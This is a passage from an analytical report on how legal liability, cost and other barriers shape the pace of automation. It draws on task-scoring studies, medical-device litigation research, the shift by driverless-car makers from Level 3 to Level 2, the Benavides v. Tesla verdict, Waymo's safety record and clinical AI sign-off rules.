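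| 1 | Following a procedure | Sensing or moving around | Custom or customer preference |
| 2 | Judgment that depends on context | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Professional standards or significant liability |
| 3 | Expert synthesis | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | Statute |
| 4 | Creating new methods | Fast, coordinated physical action | The act requires a person by definition |

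Drafting a legal brief, for instance, scores 3 for complexity and 0 for deployment difficulty, while sorting recycling by hand scores 1 and 3. Three language models scored the tasks independently, then read one another's reasoning where they disagreed and scored again. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga weighted the results by the time Americans spend on each task.

They find that 40.2% of US labour time goes on unrestricted tasks within AI's reach, meaning those that score at most 2 for complexity, 0 for deployment difficulty and at most 1 for restriction. Another 19.6% goes on restricted tasks. Professional standards account for 11.5 percentage points of this, statutes for 8.0, and acts that only a person can perform, such as sworn testimony, for 0.1.

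About a fifth of American labour time goes to restricted work, but removing every restriction would raise the share within AI's reach only from 40.2% to 44.7%. Restrictions are therefore the only barrier for 4.5% of labour time. The other 15.1 points of restricted work are also too complex or too physical for AI, by the same scoring.

The restriction axis also measures permission rather than liability. The models scored each professional standard or statute on whether it stops a licensed professional from using AI as an aid. A doctor who uses AI to interpret a scan still makes the diagnosis, so a law that reserves diagnosis for doctors doesn't count as a full restriction. This is sensible for studying assistance, but it understates the barriers to automation, because the same law could prevent the software from issuing a diagnosis alone. The axis can also miss tasks that anyone may legally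 automate but that lead to expensive claims when they go wrong, such as inspecting goods on a production line.

Only level 2 mentions liability by name, and it also covers the risk of losing one's job or credentials. Level 2 also has the weakest support. When Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga looked at ten occupations that have professional certification but no state licence, such as hydrologists and urban planners, the models had found a restriction of level 2 or higher in only four. The models also differed on how much of the work in licensed occupations is restricted, with estimates ranging from 11% to 44% for the same 18 occupations.

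Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tested another axis, for how serious the consequences of failure would be, but dropped it. It seemed to measure something real, since occupations with more fatal accidents tended to have more tasks with the top score. They dropped it partly because serious consequences can speed up automation as well as slow it down. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than people, then the worse the mistakes are, the more is lost by continuing to use people.

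The firm's decision rule leads to the same conclusion. Larger damages $D$ make automation more attractive whenever

$$s_A\,p_A < s_H\,p_H,$$

that is, whenever the firm expects to pay for less of the harm with the machine than with the person. This creates a trap for anyone who tests for liability by checking whether tasks with large damages are automated late. Liability could be bringing some of those tasks forward and pushing others back, and the average would show almost nothing. The analyst has to work out who pays for the person's errors before predicting which way liability should push.

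Cost and habit can cause long delays too. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a study by Svanberg and colleagues which found that only 23% of the computer vision tasks it examined would be worth automating at current costs. They also cite research on American manufacturers by McElheran and colleagues, in which firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, by 1.3 percentage points on average, and took about four years to recover. A firm that expected such a slump might well delay adopting AI even if nobody could sue it.

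Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classify 84% of tasks in computing occupations as digital and within AI's reach, but Anthropic's data on Claude covered only 33%, even though programmers rarely need a licence. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from habit, poor integration with existing software, liability, or people using other AI systems.

Gao and Huang combine a risk score, which sounds closer to liability, with a technical feasibility score to form an index of how likely full automation is within one to three years. But they assumed the penalty for risky activities, so their ranking of occupations can't prove that risk determines the order of automation.

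Gao and Huang tested two alternative penalties, and the ranking stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. The exact size of the penalty therefore matters little to the ranking. But a high risk score still lowered the index in both alternatives, so the test does not show whether firms apply such a penalty at all. To learn that, Gao and Huang would have had to compare the index with what firms actually automate.

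The feasibility and risk scores also overlap. The instructions to the language models put "critical moral and legal final decisions" at the lowest level of feasibility, together with complex physical work. Legal responsibility can therefore lower an activity's feasibility score before the risk score is considered. Oral surgeons and dishwashers both have an index of exactly zero, but liability is unlikely to be the reason people still wash dishes.

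A proper test could still use scores like these. Researchers could score feasibility without mentioning law, estimate liability from insurance premiums or past claims, and record when firms first let a machine do each task unsupervised. If low-liability tasks were automated before equally feasible tasks with higher liability, that would be evidence that liability causes delay. It wouldn't be conclusive, because tasks with expensive claims may differ from others in ways nobody has scored.

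### Natural experiments with medical devices

A natural experiment avoids much of this problem. Some outside event changes liability for one group of firms or products but not for a similar group, and researchers compare the two groups before and after. If $T$ is the average outcome for the affected group and $C$ the average for the comparison group, the estimated effect is

$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}).$$

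Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a general advance in technology.

After the jaw implant maker Vitek collapsed in 1990, lawsuits against its supplier DuPont alarmed companies that supplied materials for every sort of implant. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies the fall in implant innovation that followed. The 2019 draft of the study compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, using about 2,700 narrow categories of technology. It leaves out jaw and breast implants because their safety problems could have reduced innovation even if suppliers' liability had not changed.

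After 1990, the average category of non-implant devices produced 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had previously produced 0.52 fewer than the others, so without the lawsuits they would probably have produced about 1.54. The actual number was 0.56, or 36%, lower.

Galasso and Luo then test other explanations for the fall in implant patents. The two groups were not drifting apart before 1990, as they should have been if implants had already been in decline. Implant patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms selling in the United States, which had easier access to suppliers outside the country. If the cause had been patients' fear of implants, or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves, foreign firms should have suffered about as much as American ones. Finally, the fall is only slightly smaller when Galasso and Luo exclude firms that worked on both kinds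 of device, which suggests that companies moving their researchers to other devices explains at most 17% of it.

The suppliers' behaviour also suggests that they were responding to liability. In an industry survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants but kept selling them for temporary implants and other medical devices, so it could still make the materials. Analysts can look for the same pattern in AI. If a developer sells a system for one task but forbids its use for another, equally difficult task, technical limits probably aren't the reason.

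Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might withdraw instead of charging more. Suppose that buyers would pay different amounts for a unit of material, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each sale exposes the supplier to an expected legal loss of $\ell$. At a price $p$, a fraction $1-p$ of buyers will buy, so the supplier's profit is

$$(p-\ell)(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p = (1+\ell)/2$. Without liability the price is 0.5 and half the buyers buy. If $\ell$ is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once $\ell$ reaches 1, no price is both high enough to cover the loss and low enough for anyone to pay, and the supplier leaves the market. Moderate liability should therefore show up as higher prices, and severe liability as a refusal to sell.

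In 1998, Congress exempted most suppliers from liability, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years afterwards. Galasso and Luo present the recovery as an illustration, not a precise estimate, but it fits the explanation that the earlier rise in suppliers' liability had reduced innovation.

The implant market was an extreme case because it provided a tiny fraction of the suppliers' revenue, so they lost almost nothing by leaving. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could develop similarly where large suppliers of general-purpose inputs serve small, risky markets full of start-ups. A company that earns most of its money from the risky task can't leave as easily, and might respond to higher liability by making its product safer.

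Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, study how device makers respond when they themselves face mass lawsuits. They count how often 45 leading firms applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device in each of about 2,000 product categories from 1995 to 2020. They compare a firm's applications in a category during years when it faced lawsuits over that category with its applications there in other years, adjusting for industry-wide changes.

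In the categories that attracted lawsuits, a firm normally had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a given year. During litigation that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40%. For other firms selling the same type of device, it fell about half as much. Firms didn't file less often in neighbouring product categories. Applications recovered around the second year after the lawsuits ended, but a typical case lasted seven years.

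The firms probably had not run out of ideas, since they did not patent less during litigation. Galasso and Luo suggest that they were waiting for the lawsuits to end, because a plaintiff might use a redesigned product as evidence that the original was defective. Similarly, if an AI developer keeps improving and testing an unsupervised version of its system but does not release it, difficulty becomes a less convincing explanation for the delay.

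Firms may also attract lawsuits for reasons that independently affect their new products, such as rising sales or bad publicity. Galasso and Luo therefore use two features of American regulation that made lawsuits more or less likely. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that devices approved through the FDA's strictest review were exempt from many claims under state law. Lawsuits over these devices then became rarer relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices, and they were no longer linked to fewer applications.

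The other feature was a reporting system that kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of public view between 1999 and 2019. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not. A firm's liability exposure evidently depends on whether lawyers and victims can learn of its failures, so an AI system may have avoided lawsuits only because its mistakes are hard to see.

Galasso and Luo use these two features to re-estimate the effect of litigation and again find that it reduces applications. However, the new estimates imply that litigation lowers the chance of an application by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. These estimates support the direction of the effect but not its size, so the 40% figure depends on the simpler comparison.

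The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. They led to fewer reports of problems, and a smaller proportion of those reports involved death or injury. Galasso and Luo don't know how many patients used each device, so part of the improvement could reflect lower sales. Patents offer some separate support. Firms devoted a larger share of their inventions to safety during the lawsuits, and that share returned to its old level afterwards. A delay caused by liability can therefore have some value if firms spend the time making the product safer.

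These results concern actual lawsuits, but few AI cases have reached the courts so far, so firms that hesitate to automate today are mostly reacting to lawsuits that might happen. The earlier studies found that higher expected liability usually went with more research, so it would be wrong to assume that the threat of lawsuits also slows AI by 40%. Surgeons also still chose and fitted the new implants, so introducing those devices differs from automating a task with no human sign-off.

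Europe's new Product Liability Directive will soon allow a more direct test. It makes developers strictly liable when software injures someone but doesn't cover pure financial loss. Researchers could compare tasks that can injure people with office tasks of similar difficulty, before and after the rules take effect, and use the United States as a further comparison. If liability matters, automation of the riskier tasks should slow down in Europe relative to the office tasks, or developers should release safer systems there. Countries that pass their national laws late would add another comparison. The test will be imperfect because companies have known about the directive since 2024 and may have adjusted early, and because older products stay under the old rules.

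A smaller test is possible when a developer promises to cover its customers' losses. If customers stop checking the machine's work soon after the promise, and the price hasn't changed, liability was probably holding them back. But they might instead have stopped because they took the promise as a sign that the developer trusts its product. The most informative customers are therefore those who had already tested the system thoroughly, since they learn the least about its reliability from the promise.

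### When neighbouring steps move together

Demirer, Horton and colleagues offer an explanation for the order of automation that doesn't involve liability. Checking an AI's work takes time, and a person can save much of that time by letting the AI do several steps in a row and checking only the final result. A person may therefore hand over a step because the AI is already doing the steps on either side of it. They find that the steps people hand to AI tend to be next to each other, and that people use AI less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered.

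Suppose a doctor writes referral letters in three steps: collecting test results, summarising the patient's history, and drafting the letter. Each step takes four minutes by hand. The doctor can check AI-collected results in two minutes and an AI-drafted letter in two minutes, but needs five minutes to check and correct an AI summary. If the doctor writes the summary and the AI does the other two steps, the letter takes eight minutes. If the AI does all three steps and the doctor checks only the finished letter, it takes six. The doctor therefore saves time by letting the AI write the summary, even though writing it by hand is faster than checking it separately.

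Now suppose the clinic's lawyers insist that the doctor personally write the summary, because mistakes in it lead to lawsuits. The letter takes eight minutes again. The doctor also has to check the test results separately before using them, although nobody feared a lawsuit over that step. Liability for one step can keep people involved in the steps around it. Rules may therefore affect more work than the 4.5% of labour time for which they are the only barrier.

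An analyst can separate the effect of liability from that of neighbouring steps by comparing the same step in different workflows. If the delay depends on neighbouring steps, clinics will stop checking test results sooner where the AI also does the next step, even if a mistake would cost the same in either workflow. If it depends on liability, they will keep checking wherever a mistake is expensive, whatever the next step is.

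### A checklist

An analyst who wants to know why people still do a task, or still check a machine's work on it, can ask these questions in roughly this order:

1. Does the machine perform as reliably as a competent person when nobody corrects it? If not, technical difficulty may be enough to explain the delay.
2. Would automation save money if nobody could sue, after paying for new systems and the disruption of installing them? If not, the problem is cost.
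3. Does a statute or licence require a person? If firms automate when a regulator waives that rule but leaves victims' claims in place, the rule was the main barrier.
4. Do firms with the same machine make different choices when they would bear different shares of the loss? Does the developer refuse to sell its system for this task while selling it for equally difficult ones with less exposure? Either would point to liability.
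5. Do firms automate the task soon after a neighbouring step, with no change in the law? That suggests the saving comes from checking several steps at once.
6. Do firms automate after a short trial or a competitor's example, although the machine, the price and the law are the same as before? Then habit was probably the obstacle.
7. When liability exposure last changed, did this task move while similar tasks stayed where they were? A clear answer to this question should count for more than all the others.

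## Applying the test to vehicles

In early 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave up on cars that let the driver look away from the road. Both moved to driver-assistance systems that work in many more places but require the driver to keep watching. Liability is a plausible reason, because a carmaker is more likely to pay for a crash if it told the driver that watching was unnecessary. But Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has kept expanding even though its cars have no driver to share the blame.

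### Who watches the road and who pays

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a machine could drive anywhere. Nobody has built a Level 5 car. The first three columns of the table below are based on Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

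| Level | What the machine does | What the person must do | Who usually answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watch the road all the time | The driver |
| 3 | Drives alone in limited conditions | Be ready to take over when asked | The maker while the system is on, in some places by law and in others by its own promise |
| 4 | Drives alone in a limited area or limited conditions | Nothing | The company that operates the car |

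Level 2 is assistance, and Levels 3 and 4 are automation. The levels describe engineering, though, and courts and legislators decide separately who pays.

Liability is least settled at Level 3. S&P Global, which forecasts car sales, treats the manufacturer as liable from Level 3 upwards, but legal scholars consider the question murky in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026). One reason, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, is that the victim may have a claim against both the driver and the manufacturer if the car asks the driver to take over too late or the driver doesn't respond.

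In Germany, the main market for Level 3 cars, a car's registered keeper is liable for injuries the car causes, even if nobody was careless. The keeper's insurer normally pays the victim and can try to recover the money from the maker if the system was defective. Mercedes said publicly that it would take responsibility for crashes caused by a fault in its system.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles more of this in advance. Before a car counts as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and a company (normally the manufacturer or software developer) must take responsibility for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, that company faces penalties from the regulator, and the person at the wheel is immune from prosecution. The immunity ends if they ignore a proper request to take over. If no such person is in the car, a licensed operator has its own duties. The Act also makes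 it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could convince people the car drives itself.

Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim and may then claim against whoever was at fault. A carmaker therefore still wouldn't know exactly how much of the damages it would end up paying. The government had planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

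### Why Mercedes and BMW retreated

The old systems did very little for their price.

| | Eyes-off system (Level 3) | Supervised replacement (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Motorways, up to 60 km/h; €6,000 | Motorways, hands off up to 130 km/h, plus some help in cities; €1,450 on the iX3 |
| Mercedes in Germany | Motorways, up to 95 km/h | Motorways and city streets |
| Mercedes in the United States | Some highways in California and Nevada, up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather; $2,500 a year | Highways and city streets across the country |

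BMW introduced its system in March 2024 and dropped it from the updated 7 Series two years later. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the company blamed limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low for Level 3 to be profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a workable business model emerged. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* quotes a Mercedes spokesman who said in January that the company's system offered customers little and that a more useful one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that getting Level 3 certified state by state in America was difficult. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing cost, technical problems and weak consumer interest.

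These explanations fit the costs. Industry participants told the consultancy McKinsey that a Level 3 system for highways costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. If we treat a euro as a dollar, a carmaker charging €6,000 would need 250,000 buyers to recover $1.5 billion, even if the hardware were free. BMW offered the option only on its flagship saloon. A supervised system that costs half as much to develop and sells for €1,450 needs around 500,000 buyers, but BMW can put it in cheaper models. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* notes that BMW can also use it in 60 countries. The $1.5 billion is an upper figure, and a system that works only in traffic jams may have cost much less, but BMW and Mercedes would still have had to sell a great many luxury saloons to recover the cost.

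Some of the cost comes from the difficulty of handing control back to the driver. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters (republished by Claims Journal) that the car must keep driving for at least six seconds after it signals the driver to take over, and probably much longer. In six seconds a car covers 100 metres at 60 km/h and about 217 metres at 130 km/h. A Level 3 car needs backup steering, braking and power in case something breaks during that time, and Mercedes's new supervised system doesn't have these backups. Engineers would need to solve this problem even if nobody could sue.

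The evidence that liability is the main cause of the shift from Level 3 to Level 2 is weaker than some commentators suggest. Greenberg Traurig states that some carmakers left Level 3 precisely because of liability, but names none of them and gives no evidence. S&P Global lists liability, development cost and regulation as the main reasons for the shift, and its article also quotes Post's explanation about profit.

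The timing also counts against liability as the decisive obstacle. Mercedes and BMW knew about the exposure when they launched these systems, and there is no sign that it rose sharply before they withdrew them. By then, however, they had sales figures for Level 3 and a cheaper product that drivers could use in more places. Carmakers' current plans would also be hard to explain if liability were decisive. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and is testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi, both of which would expose it to more expensive crashes than a system that works in slow traffic. Ford plans to sell an eyes-off system from 2028, and General Motors and Honda have announced plans too.

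Liability could still have reduced demand indirectly, by making the product worse. S&P Global attributes the narrow operating conditions partly to the makers' responsibility for crashes. International rules now allow Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, but BMW's system worked only up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's up to 95. If the companies' lawyers insisted on those limits, liability caused some of the weak demand. But engineers who doubted the sensors would also have chosen low limits.

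Different approval rules widened the gap between the products. Under the United Nations framework, each country has to write Level 3 into its national law before anyone can use it, and few have done so. Supervised systems face fewer legal hurdles because the driver remains responsible. Who is responsible therefore affects how many countries a maker can sell in and how much it pays after a crash. Regulators also have a safety reason to be stricter about a car that nobody is supervising.

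What the companies said in public is weak evidence too. A carmaker that admitted to fearing lawsuits would seem to doubt its own product, and a plaintiff could quote the admission in court. An internal estimate of expected damages would be much more informative, as would a maker that sold the same Level 3 car only in countries where somebody else bears the loss. Without evidence like that, I'd treat liability as a contributing cost and weak demand at a high price as the better-supported explanation. <br>

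### When supervision does not protect the maker

Liability gives a carmaker a reason to choose Level 2 only if a supervising driver protects the carmaker from claims, and an American jury has put that protection in doubt.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the victims.

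The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also criticized the name "Autopilot". *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that McGee testified he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for obstacles. In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that the footage later turned out to be staged.

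The jury put most of the blame on the driver, and Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million out of $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla's total was therefore roughly $243 million, almost twice the victims' compensated loss. In the decision rule from earlier in this report, a firm's share of the damages normally lies between zero and one, but in this case it was about 1.9.

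The usual assumption about supervision still holds in many cases. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Tesla drivers. In most American states, a driver who was 67% to blame would have recovered nothing. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness didn't reduce their claims in that way.

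The facts were also unusually bad for Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla denied having certain data from the crash, that an outside researcher retrieved it, and that the trial judge later sanctioned the company for willful violations. Courts had dismissed many similar cases, or Tesla had settled them. A carmaker with cautious advertising and a camera that monitors the driver would probably face a smaller risk. But it couldn't safely assume that its own share of the liability would be zero, so moving from Level 3 to Level 2 saves less than it first appears.

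Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes. By my arithmetic, that limit would leave Tesla owing about $170 million, still more than the victims' full loss. The appeal was pending that summer, and in late November a lawyer interviewed in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) still cited the verdict as a possible precedent. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

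Business and insurance groups supporting Tesla make a serious argument against the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) states that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that the missing features had drawbacks, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and risk being hit from behind. If juries punish a company for adding one safety feature without adding others, companies may add none. This argument is stronger against the braking claim than against the claim about where Autopilot could operate. Blocking a system on unsuitable roads makes it less convenient, but it's hard to see how that would make the car more dangerous.

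Since 2019, supervised systems have taken over far more of the driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles city streets but is still Level 2. In TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), one Uber driver in San Francisco estimated that he relied on Tesla's driver assistance about 95% of the time. Tesla now uses an interior camera to check that drivers are watching, which answers one of the complaints in *Benavides*. But it has also promoted the system to people in their eighties and nineties as a way to stay independent. One lawyer told Osmonbekov that people who need the software because of slow reactions or failing eyesight are poor backups for it. A jury could reasonably ask whether Tesla expected such drivers to supervise.

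### Why Waymo accepted the exposure

Waymo automated a harder task than BMW or Mercedes did. Its cars handle junctions, cyclists and pedestrians without a driver, while their Level 3 systems mostly followed slow traffic along a motorway. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in Phoenix. If its software causes a crash, the victim can bring a claim against Waymo, which built the driving system and runs the service.

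Saving a driver's wages makes that exposure much easier to bear. Suppose, with invented costs, that a taxi driver earns $20 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour, which comes to $1.33 a mile. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If each crash, including those that other people caused, cost the company $100,000 in damages, its liability would be about 7 cents a mile. Damages would have to average about $2 million per injury crash to use up the whole saving. Ordinary damages therefore need not prevent Waymo from making a profit, though it may still not make one, because the saving also has to pay for the sensors, remote staff and years of development.

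The same 7 cents would matter more to a carmaker selling Level 3. If an owner paid €6,000 for the option and used it for 20,000 miles over the life of the car, the maker would earn about 30 cents a mile, again treating a euro as a dollar. Liability would equal more than a fifth of that, compared with a twentieth of the taxi driver's wage. The carmaker's liability is probably lower than 7 cents a mile, because slow motorway traffic should cause fewer injuries than city driving. Neither company used to pay for the mistakes of the drivers it replaced, so the liability is a new cost for both.

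Rare, enormous awards change the calculation because a wealthy company can carry risks that would bankrupt a start-up. A single award as large as the one in *Benavides* would have cost Waymo about 90 cents for every driverless mile it had driven by June 2026. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could pay it. A carmaker that had sold a €6,000 option on 10,000 cars would have taken in only a quarter of that amount. Greenberg Traurig reports that California, Nevada and Arizona require about $5 million of insurance for driverless testing, which would cover a small part of such a loss. Whatever insurance Waymo buys, Alphabet's wealth lets it partly insure itself.

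Waymo also controls its cars after they enter service, while a carmaker has only limited control over the cars it has sold. Waymo decides where its cars drive, maintains their sensors and can take the whole fleet off a type of road at once. It did this in November 2026. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept running on city streets. A carmaker that switched off a feature its customers had paid for would anger thousands of owners.

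A regulator forced the first step in the freeway pause. Nobody was hurt, so no damages claim preceded it. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue notices to the company when a driverless car breaks traffic law, and those notices can affect its permits. Losing permission to drive may be a larger threat to an operator than losing a lawsuit.

Another advantage is that the sensors on a Waymo car record what happened in a crash, which helps the company improve the software and dispute claims when someone else was at fault. Mueller notes that Waymo cars were rarely the striking vehicle in crashes with other vehicles, so other drivers' insurers probably pay for many of the injuries.

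A robotaxi company can fail even if it has money and controls its own fleet. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, a little over a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended the company's permits. Judging from Waymo alone would make operator liability seem easier to bear than it is.

Tesla runs a small robotaxi service but leaves the owners of its private cars responsible for supervising them. Liability seems to drive that choice, but Tesla's reliability is also in question. Osmonbekov reports that its robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, about eight times the average American rate. This comparison overstates the gap, because robotaxi companies report minor bumps that ordinary drivers don't. In an IIHS study of other companies' cars, only 22% of the reported crashes were serious enough that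 a person would probably have told the police. If the same proportion applied to Tesla, its crash rate would still be above the human average, but less than twice as high, so Tesla would still have a technical reason to keep drivers watching.

Private cars have mostly stayed at Level 2, where the driver is responsible for crashes, while robotaxis have gone to Level 4, where the operator is. Few companies have stayed at Level 3. This overall pattern resembles Obidzinski and Oytana's model of machines that hand control back to people, in which a manufacturer prefers a low-autonomy system when users are liable and a high-autonomy one when the manufacturer is. We can't tell from the model whether liability caused the pattern, because Level 3 is also expensive and awkward to engineer.

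### What the safety records show

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company chose the methods and the human benchmark, but it uses crash reports that regulators require and publishes the data for others to check.

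Two of Waymo's choices noticeably affect the result. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of their injury crashes to the police, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% by my calculation. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is sensible, since a car that works downtown shouldn't be compared with a driver in a quiet suburb, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model of how dangerous each area is.

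Independent researchers found similar results using older data. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Eric Teoh and colleagues examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report, then compared the rest with police-reported crashes in the same cities. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The study still relied on Waymo for the number of miles, which companies don't have to disclose.

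The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is strong for city streets, but it doesn't cover freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, so the 82% figure doesn't show whether its cars were safe on the roads it stopped using in November. The cars also haven't driven far enough to establish how often they kill people. American drivers are involved in about one death every 80 million miles, so average human driving over Waymo's total distance would produce only three or four.

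Supervised systems have no comparable record. IIHS (2024) describes two studies of BMW and Nissan cars by IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Using insurance data, HLDI found that automatic emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other vehicles, but that adding a Level 2 system produced no further statistically significant reduction.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then looked at police reports from 17 states. Among Nissans, cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash-avoidance features, and those with the Level 2 system had 62% fewer. But the apparent benefit of the Level 2 system was just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use it. The differences were greatest in the dark, and cars with the Level 2 system were also more likely to have good headlights, which could explain part of the result. For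 BMW, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

Neither study had data on whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were from model years 2013 to 2019. Newer systems with camera monitoring may do better, or they may do worse because they work in more places and give drivers less to do. Mueller cites research in which people who trusted these systems too much failed to intervene even when they saw the hazard.

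Waymo's 82% isn't directly comparable with these results, because professionals maintain its cars and the supervised systems mainly run on faster roads. But S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 through 2030, and buyers have little evidence that the Level 2 systems prevent crashes that automatic braking doesn't already prevent. Too few people drove the Level 3 cars, in too limited conditions, for anyone to tell whether Mercedes and BMW made driving safer or more dangerous by withdrawing them.

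## Applying the test to medical devices and clinical decisions

Most medical AI in the United States resembles a Level 2 car. The software marks a suspicious patch on a scan or suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor checks it, signs the report and is responsible for the result. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had about 1,450 entries by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), puts radiology's share at roughly three-quarters. Only a few devices are allowed to work without a doctor reading the image.

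### Why a doctor usually signs

A device reaches the market more easily if a doctor stays in the process. The FDA clears most AI devices because it finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, so the developer of a new aid for radiologists can cite an older one. Mousa explains that the developer of a system meant to work alone must also prove that it will reject blurry images, images from unfamiliar scanners and anything else outside its competence. The standard is higher because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

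Congress exempted some advisory software from FDA regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption covers certain programs that make recommendations to a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for them. A developer that removed the professional would lose the exemption.

Payment rules are also written on the assumption that a doctor is involved. From 2001, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for a screening mammogram if they used computer-aided detection, an early kind of software that marked possible tumours. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. The money went to the radiologist who reported the scan, so a clinic couldn't collect it without a radiologist. Today, a hospital that wanted software to issue reports alone would still have to seek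 exceptions to the usual billing rules.

Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and Mousa reports that standard malpractice insurance contracts now often cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Like the suppliers that abandoned implant makers in the 1990s, these insurers refuse the risk rather than price it. But the physician-review requirement, unlike the new exclusions in general liability policies, gives hospitals a reason to keep human sign-off, because they lose their cover without it.

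Insurers and the FDA both worry about a single fault that injures many patients. It is therefore hard to attribute the doctor's signature to liability alone, because a regulator concerned only with harm would probably have required it too.

### Radiology: capable software and record demand for doctors

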